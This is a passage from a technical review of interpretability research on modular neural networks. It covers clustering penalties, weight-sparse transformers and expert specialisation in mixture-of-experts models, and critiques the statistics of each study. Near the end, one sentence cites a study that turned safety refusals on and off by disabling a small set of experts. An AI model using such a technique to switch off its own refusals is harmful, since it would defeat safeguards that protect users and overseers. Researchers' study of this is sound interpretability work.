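None of these studies trained anything larger than a two-layer transformer. Liu and colleagues had to change that transformer to suit BIMT. They removed its normalisation layers, which work against sparsity. They also allowed neurons to be swapped only within an attention head, although whole heads could be swapped too, and required every layer that adds to a token's list of numbers to keep the list in the same order. The task was to infer a slope from one example and use it to predict a new value. The model became very sparse, but no single neuron represented the slope exactly.

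The number of trial swaps grows with the width of a layer, the number of layers and $k$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in T5-Large, checking 30 neurons would take about 123,000 trials and cover less than 1% of the layer.

Measurements of the computational overhead differ. Nainani found that swapping increased memory use during training by almost half and made training much slower. Soligo and colleagues reported only 17% more training time, mostly from the penalty, but their layers had just 32 neurons.

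Even if the computation were feasible, nobody could read a drawing of a billion connections, so large networks would need automatic module detection like that of Soligo and colleagues. The user also has to choose the geometry in advance, and a line or grid may not suit the task. A penalty on connections between chosen groups doesn't require giving neurons positions or swapping them.

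## A training loss for separate clusters

Training can also reward separate clusters directly, without giving neurons positions in space. In 2021, Filan and colleagues tried penalising connections between clusters throughout training, and also tried changing only the starting weights. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) used a simpler loss and got almost complete separation, which made it possible to check whether separate clusters are easier to understand.

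### Penalising eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to use as a loss because it depends on a division into clusters that can change abruptly during training. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights. The Cheeger inequalities from graph theory show that a network is easy to divide into $k$ clusters if its $k$th eigenvalue is low. The four-neuron network with weights 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a second eigenvalue of 0.5. Halving the two weights of 1, which run between the clusters, lowers it to 0.29, and removing them lowers it to 0.

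To train on an eigenvalue, we need to know how it responds to each weight. For a symmetric version of the Laplacian, $L$, with the same eigenvalues, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_k}{\partial L_{ij}} = u_i u_j$$

where $u$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda_k$, scaled to length 1. In the example, neurons A and C have positive entries in the second eigenvector, while B and D have negative ones. Weakening the connection between A and D therefore lowers the eigenvalue, and weakening the one between A and C raises it.

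The penalty has a loophole. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But it makes the outgoing connections look weak, so a clustering algorithm can cut them with almost no penalty. To close this loophole, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2.

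Computing the eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the researchers noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore tested the penalty on small networks, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and shrank the MNIST digits to 7 × 7 pixels. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The table shows averages over ten networks of each kind, with the n-cut for 12 clusters.

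| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut, but it lowered the n-cut of copies with shuffled weights even more. On average, the penalised networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

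The results were better with pruning. The n-cut fell by 1.60 in the networks and by 1.12 in their shuffled copies, so the gap between them grew from 0.32 to 0.80. Even so, 46% of the connection strength attached to a cluster still led out of it. The error rate of the pruned networks also rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, so Filan and colleagues' statement that little accuracy was lost is true only of the unpruned networks.

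### Starting with clusters

Their other method takes less computation because it acts only once, before training. They randomly gave every hidden neuron one of $c$ tags. They then multiplied each weight between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by $1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$. With ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, the factors are 0.6 and 4.6. About nine in ten connections are between neurons with different tags, so the average size of the weights stays the same, but the share of total connection strength between neurons with the same tag rises from about 10% to 46%.

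After that, they trained the networks as usual. The table compares networks with ordinary and clustered starting weights.

| Network | Pruned | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, clustered start | Shuffled copies, clustered start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | no | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |
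| Small convolutional, MNIST | no | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | yes | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 |

In the pruned perceptrons, the gap between the networks and their copies was 3.45 on MNIST, far larger than the gap achieved with the penalty, and accuracy was practically unchanged. Pruning probably helps because it removes the smallest weights, and the weights between different tags started out smaller.

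The method had much less effect on convolutional networks. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks or the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower n-cut than all its copies. The comparison is a little unfair, since Filan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.8$ for these networks, which makes the same-tag factor only 2.8.

Even the good results are hard to interpret. The tags were random, so the clusters began as an arbitrary division, and nothing in training required that division to be undone. Filan and colleagues didn't switch these clusters off to see whether they had acquired functions.

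### The share of weight inside clusters

 Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure clusterability one weight matrix at a time. They divide the matrix's input neurons and its output neurons into $k$ clusters each and pair them up. Their measure is the share of squared weight that stays inside a cluster:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

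For the weights 3, 1, 1 and 3, $C$ is (9 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.9. Without the squares, the share would be 6/8 = 0.75, so a network can look more separate by this measure than by its n-cut.

The 2024 paper used the weights themselves, and its printed formula doesn't take their absolute values, so weights of 3 and −3 inside the clusters would cancel out. The paper also called the measure "enmeshment", although a higher value means the clusters are less enmeshed.

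With $k$ clusters of equal size, $C$ is about $1/k$ by chance. Unequal clusters can raise this baseline. If one cluster contains 90% of the neurons on both sides and the other contains 10%, $C$ is about 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 by chance. The n-cut guards against this by dividing by each cluster's volume.

Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in ordinary networks, using spectral clustering adapted to a single matrix. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, $C$ was only about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Grouping neurons by which weights change together during training helped slightly. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, $C$ was 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, where chance is 0.25.

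### Rewarding separation

They then added $C$ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and predicting text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The 2025 paper puts a minus sign before the reward term in one section and a plus sign in another. If the term stands for $C$, a plus sign would penalize separation, but $C$ rose close to 1 in training, so the code must have rewarded separation.

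If $S$ is the sum of all the squared weights, the reward enlarges a weight $w$ inside a cluster in proportion to $2w(1-C)/S$ and shrinks a weight between clusters in proportion to $2wC/S$. In the example, these quantities are 0.03 for each weight of 3 and 0.09 for each weight of 1. As $C$ approaches 1, the push on the weights inside clusters disappears. The reward then acts much like L2 regularisation applied only to the weights between clusters.

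In 2024, the researchers trained each network for one pass through the data, found clusters by spectral clustering, and trained for ten more passes with the new loss. They later found that a good initial clustering made no lasting difference, so they divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. This is reasonable in a network that starts from random weights, because its hidden neurons are interchangeable, but those of a pretrained language model are not. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the weights in a matrix run between clusters, and training has to shrink them regardless of their function.

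The rescaling loophole exists here too. Suppose a ReLU neuron gets its input from other clusters but sends its output to its own cluster. Dividing its incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises $C$ in both matrices without changing what the network computes. Golechha and colleagues don't describe a correction for this, which is one reason to rely more on their ablations than on $C$.

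### How much separation the models tolerated

The loss separated the weights well. The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 reached a $C$ of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly, and all its weight matrices became completely clusterable. It represented the numbers with sines and cosines in much the same way as an ordinary transformer, so it had apparently learned the same algorithm.

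Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on Wikipedia text and applied the loss to the feed-forward blocks. After two passes through the data, Pythia-70m's $C$ rose from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. In GPT-2 small, they measured how high $C$ could go in each layer before performance began to drop. The matrices that lead into the feed-forward neurons could reach a higher $C$ than those that lead out, except in the first layer.

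In the CIFAR-10 network, the separation applies to only one matrix between two layers of 64 neurons. This matrix has 4,096 weights, about 1.5% of the network's total. All four clusters receive their input through the same earlier layers, and all four feed into the same output layer.

### One cluster on, one cluster off

For each cluster, Golechha and colleagues set the activations of all the others to zero to test whether it was sufficient, and switched off that cluster alone to test whether it was necessary.

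In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters seemed to specialise in particular classes. One was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third recognised ships by itself and helped with airplanes and birds. The researchers suggest this is because ships, airplanes and birds all have a pointed front. Blue backgrounds are at least as likely an explanation, since Csordás and colleagues found that a network without its airplane weights confused airplanes with ships and birds.

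A network with only one cluster left on can easily pass the test of sufficiency for the wrong reason, since it would get all the ships right by answering "ship" to every picture. To rule this out, the researchers would have to report how often it answers "ship" to pictures of other things. They would also need to run the same test on an ordinary network split into four arbitrary groups, because a quarter of any layer may favour some classes over others.

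The full network was over 95% accurate on every class, which is very high for a network with a single convolutional layer. That figure may be the accuracy on the training images, in which case the clusters could partly reflect memorised images.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers took predictions that the full model got right and counted how many of the four clusters failed on each one with the other three turned off. All four failed on about 30% of the predictions in the ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

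The 2025 paper gives two incompatible readings of these counts. In a figure caption, the count is the number of clusters a prediction needs, so a count of one would be a sign of specialisation. But in the appendix, a count of one means that one cluster failed and each of the other three succeeded alone. On that reading, the clusters in the modular model were largely interchangeable, so it would be pointless to ask which one handles a given sentence. Fine-tuning may also have made the model depend less on its feed-forward blocks, so that switching off most of a block mattered less.

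### Smaller circuits

The most consistent benefit was in circuit size. For each class, an algorithm repeatedly removed connections that did not affect the network's performance on that class. The effective circuit size is the fraction of the network's parameters that remain.

On CIFAR-10, the effective circuits of the unclustered network were 61.25% larger on average than those of the clustered network, and between 33% and 90% larger for individual classes. All these circuits made up about 1% of their network or less. On MNIST, the unclustered circuits were about 38% larger on average, but only 8% larger for one of the digits.

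This doesn't show that the clusters themselves helped. With four clusters and a $C$ of 0.99, roughly three-quarters of the weights in the clustered matrix are close to zero, so the algorithm has fewer useful connections to keep. A fair control would be a network with the same number of near-zero weights placed at random. If its circuits were just as small, the benefit would come from sparsity.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that modular layers should be simpler. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer can grow exponentially with its width, so four narrow clusters can hold far fewer features than one wide layer. For a layer of 64 neurons, they compare $e^{64}$ with $4e^{16}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$ with $4 \times 10^{7}$. This comparison leaves out a constant in their formula, $e^{\epsilon^2 n/8}$, where $n$ is the width and $\epsilon$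 is the allowed distortion. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the full formula guarantees room for only about seven directions in either case, so it isn't useful for a layer this small. It also concerns how many features a layer could store, which may be very different from how many it does store.

### Separation and specialisation

Both papers conclude that training for modularity aids interpretability. The 2024 paper bases this on specialised clusters and smaller circuits in two image classifiers, and the 2025 paper extends the claim to language models.

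The case for specialisation is weaker than the case for smaller circuits. The loss rewards clusters only for being separate, not for doing different jobs. Four clusters that all do the same job would satisfy it perfectly, as would the two unconnected groups that each detect both dogs and darkness. Béna and Goodman's modules also specialised only weakly, even when few connections ran between them.

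The size of the clusters may matter too. Golechha and colleagues tested specialisation with four clusters, but a network's functional parts could be much smaller than a quarter of a layer. If so, each cluster would mix many functions and look as general as the whole layer. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to a task than circuits made of whole blocks.

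To check this, someone could train the same network with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 clusters and compare each version's specialisation with that of an ordinary network divided the same way. A clear peak would suggest that cluster size matters. If specialisation stayed at the ordinary network's level, the clusters would probably need something else in the training or the data to make them specialise.

### Sparse weights without clusters

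Researchers can also aim for small circuits without dividing the network into clusters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

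They tested the models on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes (neurons or similarly small units) that performs the task well enough while every other node is fixed at its average activation. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

For the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit alone severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The factor of 16 isn't directly comparable with the 61.25% for clusters, because the networks, tasks and measures differ, but it suggests that sparsity alone can shrink circuits a great deal.

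The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

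Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, since two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An accurate description should allow predictions of this kind, but few of the modules in earlier studies had descriptions good enough to attempt them.

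However, these circuits are not separate modules. The table shows how many edges connect the main components of each circuit to the rest of the network.

| Task | Components | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 4 | 41 |
| Nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Type of a variable | 7 | 100 |

The circuit for quotation marks uses only 9 of the 41 edges. The components of the bracket circuit have so many other connections that Gao and colleagues doubt anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. An algorithm that looks for isolated groups would probably miss all three circuits. A person can understand them because each has few parts and each part does something simple.

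Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they seemed simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

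They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. Translating this change into the dense model made it much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Both are early results on four-layer models.

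*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights, the smallest parts of a network. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even if every weight had a reliable label, a person would still need a way to group millions of them. Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, partly for efficiency and partly because using only some of the parameters for each token might itself reduce superposition.

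## What experts do in mixture-of-experts language models

Most of the largest language models now have mixture-of-experts layers. Their designers added these layers to save computation rather than to make the models interpretable, so researchers can use them to test whether interpretable modules appear as a by-product. The experts in a layer are separate by construction, but it is still an open question what each one does and whether the model depends on it for that function.

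### Topics or tokens?

The first studies of whether experts specialise by subject contradicted each other. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which run for each token. Its developers looked for specialists in subjects such as biology by running the model on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source. To their surprise, the router divided physics-style LaTeX papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in nearly the same proportions. Only a set of mathematics questions was divided slightly differently. OpenMoE, also from 2024, found that the choice of expert depended on the token itself and hardly at all on its context. But OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, both from 2024, reported experts that specialised in whole domains.

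In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that both sides counted how often the router selected each expert on text that people had already labelled. The researcher chooses the labels, which are usually coarse, such as "code" or "maths". They apply to whole documents, although the router selects experts token by token. The count also ignores the weight the router gives each expert, so an expert with a very small weight counts as much as one with a large weight.

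This method can support either answer. Suppose an expert runs on every number and nothing else, and numbers make up 30% of the tokens in maths problems but 2% in novels. Someone who sorts the text by topic will find that the expert runs 15 times as often on maths as on novels and call it a maths expert, while someone who sorts by token will call it a number expert.

Counting tokens by topic can also miss specialisation. Suppose one expert processes equations and drug doses, while another processes theorem names and anatomical terms. If each processes half of the tokens in mathematics and half in medicine, the count shows no specialisation, even though the two experts process different kinds of content within each topic.

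What experts do also depends on the layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a piece of code, and ran both through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The word went to mostly the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE showed no effect of context because its developers hadn't trained it long enough. Mixtral may be a special case too, since they think its experts probably started as copies of one dense network.

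### A toy model of routing

In theory, experts should be easier to interpret than ordinary layers, because features in different experts don't share neurons and so can't interfere with one another. If a dense layer stores 20 features, each can interfere with 19 others. Splitting them evenly among four experts reduces that number to four.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by adding a router to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert is trained to compress a set of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. They gave a dense network 20 dimensions for 100 features, and divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. This number fell towards one, which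 would mean no superposition, as the number of experts increased. The dense network also had the lowest error, so superposition was useful, although mixtures with more experts came closer to matching it.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the result to routing sparsity, but the three mixtures ran similar shares of their experts (25%, 20% and 25%) and differed in the number and size of those experts. In a smaller experiment that ran one expert out of one, two or three, superposition fell as routing became sparser, but total capacity grew at the same time.

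Their measure of features per dimension is also ambiguous. It averages over the experts, weighted by how much the router uses each one, then divides by $k$, the number of experts that run. The paper describes this usage both as probabilities of selection, which add up to $k$, and as rescaled router weights, which add up to one. If the code used the router weights, the measure would be five times too low for the mixture with $k = 5$.

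The router's starting weights strongly affected what each expert stored. In one experiment, four experts with five dimensions each had to store 20 features of unequal importance. When the router initially sent the five most important features to the first expert, that expert stored four of them cleanly, in nearly separate directions, and the other experts stored none of theirs as cleanly. When the router initially sent each expert five random features, each expert cleanly stored only the most important one or few of them. In an experiment with 1,000 experts, 46% stored no feature cleanly after an ordinary random start, compared with 34% when the router started with a set of features assigned to each expert.

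The features in these experiments occur independently, so they don't form topics that experts could specialize in. An expert's features belong together only because the router happened to group them at the start. Routing can therefore reduce interference inside an expert without giving the expert an identifiable function.

### Probing single neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same effect in real language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept:

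1. Choose a concept, such as "this token is in a superscript", and collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of it.
2. For each neuron, find the difference between its average activation on the examples and on the other tokens.
3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences.
4. Train a simple classifier on those neurons, using three-quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.

If one neuron is enough, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. If the classifier needs 32, the concept is spread out.

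They tested six mixtures of experts and six dense models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts from LaTeX, 20 from code, and 10 simple properties such as containing a digit. For each concept and each $k$, they reported the best $F_1$ score (the combination of precision and recall used earlier for visual modules) in any layer of a dense model or any expert of a mixture.

The experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, so the advantage doesn't come from total size alone. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did better than comparable dense models but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

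However, a best score depends on how many attempts there were. The number of probes for each concept and each $k$ follows from the number of layers and experts:

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Share active | Probes to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | – | – | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 25% | 256 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 6.25% | 6,144 |

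In both comparisons, the winner had at least 24 times as many probes to choose from. Each expert was also tested on fewer tokens, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens the router sent to it. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test.

If every probe had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of 6,144 probes, each tested on 78 tokens, would typically score about 95% through luck, while the best of 32, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%. Real probes differ in quality, so these figures don't estimate the actual bias, but they show that it could be large. The paper describes only one split of the data, into training and test tokens. Choosing the best probe on a third set would have removed this bias.

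Keeping only the routed tokens creates a second problem, because the router may already have done most of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are superscripts, a classifier that always answers "superscript" has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ score of 0.95, without using any neuron. On the balanced tokens used for a dense model, the same classifier has an $F_1$ score of only 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they kept it deliberately to study what happens inside the expert. That aim is reasonable, but the comparison then doesn't separate the effect of the neurons from that of the router.

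A fairer test would probe all the neurons in a layer together on all the tokens, with neurons in inactive experts counted as zero. Another would divide the dense layers into small groups of neurons, as MoEfication does, and include those groups in the comparison.

The probes also don't establish that a neuron is monosemantic. A perfect score with one neuron shows that the neuron can identify a concept, but it may also respond to other things. The LaTeX concepts came from a collection of scientific papers, so a neuron that responded to both superscripts and recipes could still have scored perfectly.

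### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to whole experts. They ran about two million tokens from the Pile through each model in 32-token snippets. For each expert, they found the 40 snippets where it had its strongest effect, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They gave a language model 20 of these, along with the words the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then had it use the label to tell ten of the remaining snippets from ten that belonged to other experts.

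Most labels had an $F_1$ score above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. The labels describe tasks much narrower than a school subject. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues lists of Iranian provinces and districts, and a third completes the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, and that both sides of the earlier dispute were partly wrong.

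One label failed because it was too narrow. The expert responded to verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but because a few of its snippets contained "defeat" and "prevail", the label described it as predicting verbs of achievement. Every snippet this label picked out was correct, but it missed nine out of ten of the expert's snippets, including those with "pull" and "call", so its score was 0.18.

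More generally, the 40 strongest snippets show only a tiny part of an expert's work. Two million tokens make about 62,500 snippets, and an average expert in OLMoE runs on one token in eight, so it is active somewhere in nearly all of them. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested the same labelling method on ordinary text, where an expert often does more routine work. It compared several ways of describing an expert, using 15 snippets in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't.

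| Description of the expert | $F_1$, gpt-oss-20b | $F_1$, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "yes") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of its 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labels did worse than a simple list of tokens on OLMoE, and 19% of them scored zero. Some of the drop from 0.8 comes from the test, which was less balanced and stricter about what counted as a match. On a balanced set of ten positive and ten negative snippets, always answering "yes" would already score 0.67. But the drop also suggests that a label can fit the text an expert responds to most strongly and still be wrong about most of what the expert does.

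To check whether the labels described the experts' causal effects, Herbst and colleagues made up sentences based on them. For an expert that seemed to complete idioms, they used "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each, ranking all 64 experts in the layer by how much they directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight.

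Being in the top eight is weak evidence because only eight experts run for each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The control is also weak. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert 80% of the time, but it leaves out an average expert in OLMoE 87.5% of the time. The more convincing result is that the router consistently selected the labelled expert on sentences written for it. The method, direct logit attribution, only adds up contributions to the output. It doesn't test whether removing the expert changes the prediction, and it leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

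Another piece of evidence for narrow jobs comes from scoring how far an expert's tokens differ from the layer's average. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and found that late experts looked much more specialised with 5,000. But a finer division almost always raises such a score. An expert that promotes only words about bees may promote biology words in general at the usual rate, so it looks specialised only when the groups are narrow. If the narrow groups are subdivisions of the broad ones, no expert can look specialised only when the groups are broad. The higher score alone therefore doesn't show which level of grouping describes the expert best.

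### Dividing a layer's output between experts

Zhuo and colleagues avoid choosing the categories in advance by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network designed to undo superposition. It converts a list of numbers from inside the model into a much longer list of entries, called latents, all but a few of which are zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original list from them. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable feature, such as Java import statements, although a feature can also split across several latents.

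They trained one autoencoder on the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million latents each. When latent $i$ is active, its value is a weighted sum of the entries of the layer's output, $y$, plus a constant. Since $y$ adds up the experts' outputs $u_j$, each multiplied by its router weight $g_j$, the value divides exactly between the experts:

$$f_i = w_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

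Suppose two experts run with router weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and $w_i \cdot u_j$ is 1 for the first and 6 for the second. They contribute 0.6 and 2.4, so the expert with the smaller router weight supplies 80% of the total. Counting selections would give them equal shares. Zhuo and colleagues ignore the constant and any negative contributions when they calculate the shares.

The contributions were much less even than the router weights. At layer 30, the largest expert contribution to an active latent averaged 0.512 of the total, while the largest router weight averaged 0.231. The second-largest contribution and weight were closer, at 0.185 and 0.169. The top expert could differ each time, so these averages show that a few experts dominate at any one moment, but not that experts have consistent roles.

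Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of each latent's activation over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominating a latent if its average share was at least 20%. At layer 30, 62.1% of latents had exactly one dominant expert, 23% had two, and 13.6% had none. Layers 4 and 46 gave similar results, with 57.4% and 56.7% having exactly one. The threshold is fairly low, so a latent with one dominant expert may still get most of its activation from the others. But most pairs of experts dominated almost no latents in common, and about half of the latents each expert dominated had no other dominant expert.

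They then had a language model describe up to 2,000 latents for each expert at layer 30. The table shows how many of these descriptions fit the expert's main theme, compared with a random sample from the other experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
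| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Counting how often each expert is selected on "code" would group the first two together, although they deal with quite different parts of programming. When a language model sorted the 128 experts by their labels, it put 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning, but 21 dealt with the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure, rather than a school subject.

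The percentages in the table are shares of the latents that an expert dominates, and they don't account for how often each latent is active. Suppose an expert dominates 867 Java latents that are each active 100 times and 133 other latents that are each active 10,000 times. Java accounts for 86.7% of the latents but about 6% of the activations. The second figure is the better measure of what the expert usually does.

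These four experts are among the clearest cases. Expert 72 at the same layer, by contrast, deals with both algorithms and physical exercise, and its automatic label is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness".

### Removing an expert

Both studies find that experts specialize more narrowly than "code" or "biology", and that a list of tokens misses much of what an expert does. Both include Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their agreement doesn't depend only on different models behaving alike. They disagree about how simple an expert's label can be. Herbst and colleagues give each expert one role, while Zhuo and colleagues' method can find two unrelated roles for the same expert.

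Neither study removes an expert. Zhuo and colleagues suggest testing whether removing one mainly affects the latents it dominates. If expert 50 is correctly labeled a Java expert, removing it should make the model worse at Java but not at web pages or geometry. If performance on Java doesn't drop, experts in the other 47 layers may be compensating, so the researchers would need to remove likely Java experts from several layers before concluding that the label was wrong.

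Lasy and colleagues cite two related studies from other groups. One removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. The other turned safety refusals on and off by disabling a small set of experts. So some experts matter more than others for a particular job, but Lasy and colleagues point out that this job may not be the only one an expert does. An expert that often runs on Spanish may still run mostly on other inputs.

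### Several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert normally has to handle several kinds of text, because a model deals with far more kinds than it has experts in a layer. They distinguish experts that take similar kinds, which together make up a domain, from experts that take unrelated kinds, an arrangement they call superposed specialisation.

One reason to expect a single expert to handle unrelated subjects is that they interfere with each other less. Spices and C++ seldom occur in the same token, so an expert can use the same neurons for both. The other reason is that training usually penalises uneven use of the experts. If a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens over all the experts. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of four million tokens, presumably with many subjects in each. It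 could matter more in models that apply the penalty to small parts of a batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a study in which applying it that way removed specialisation by topic.

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 latents would all fall into one group if it had a single narrow domain, and into about 16.6 groups if the latents were random. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE.

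This rules out experts with only one narrow theme, but the result is still about a third of the way from chance to a single group. A coherent Java expert might also have latents in several groups, such as databases, phones and error messages. Some examples are harder to explain this way, such as an expert that ran on both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

The RouterInterp method deals with this by describing several of an expert's jobs at once. It picks 45 latents for each expert, shows a language model text where each latent was active with and without the expert, and asks for one combined description. These descriptions scored highest in the earlier table, but Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that they get longer as the number of latents grows. The transparency argument depends on short labels, and a truthful description that lists a dozen unrelated things is a poor substitute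 for them.

Their results may be compatible with those of Zhuo and colleagues, who studied a different model and a different stage of the computation. RouterInterp describes what makes the router choose an expert, while the autoencoder on the layer's output describes what the expert adds. An expert may run on many kinds of token and still make its largest contributions to one theme.

### Routing by similarity

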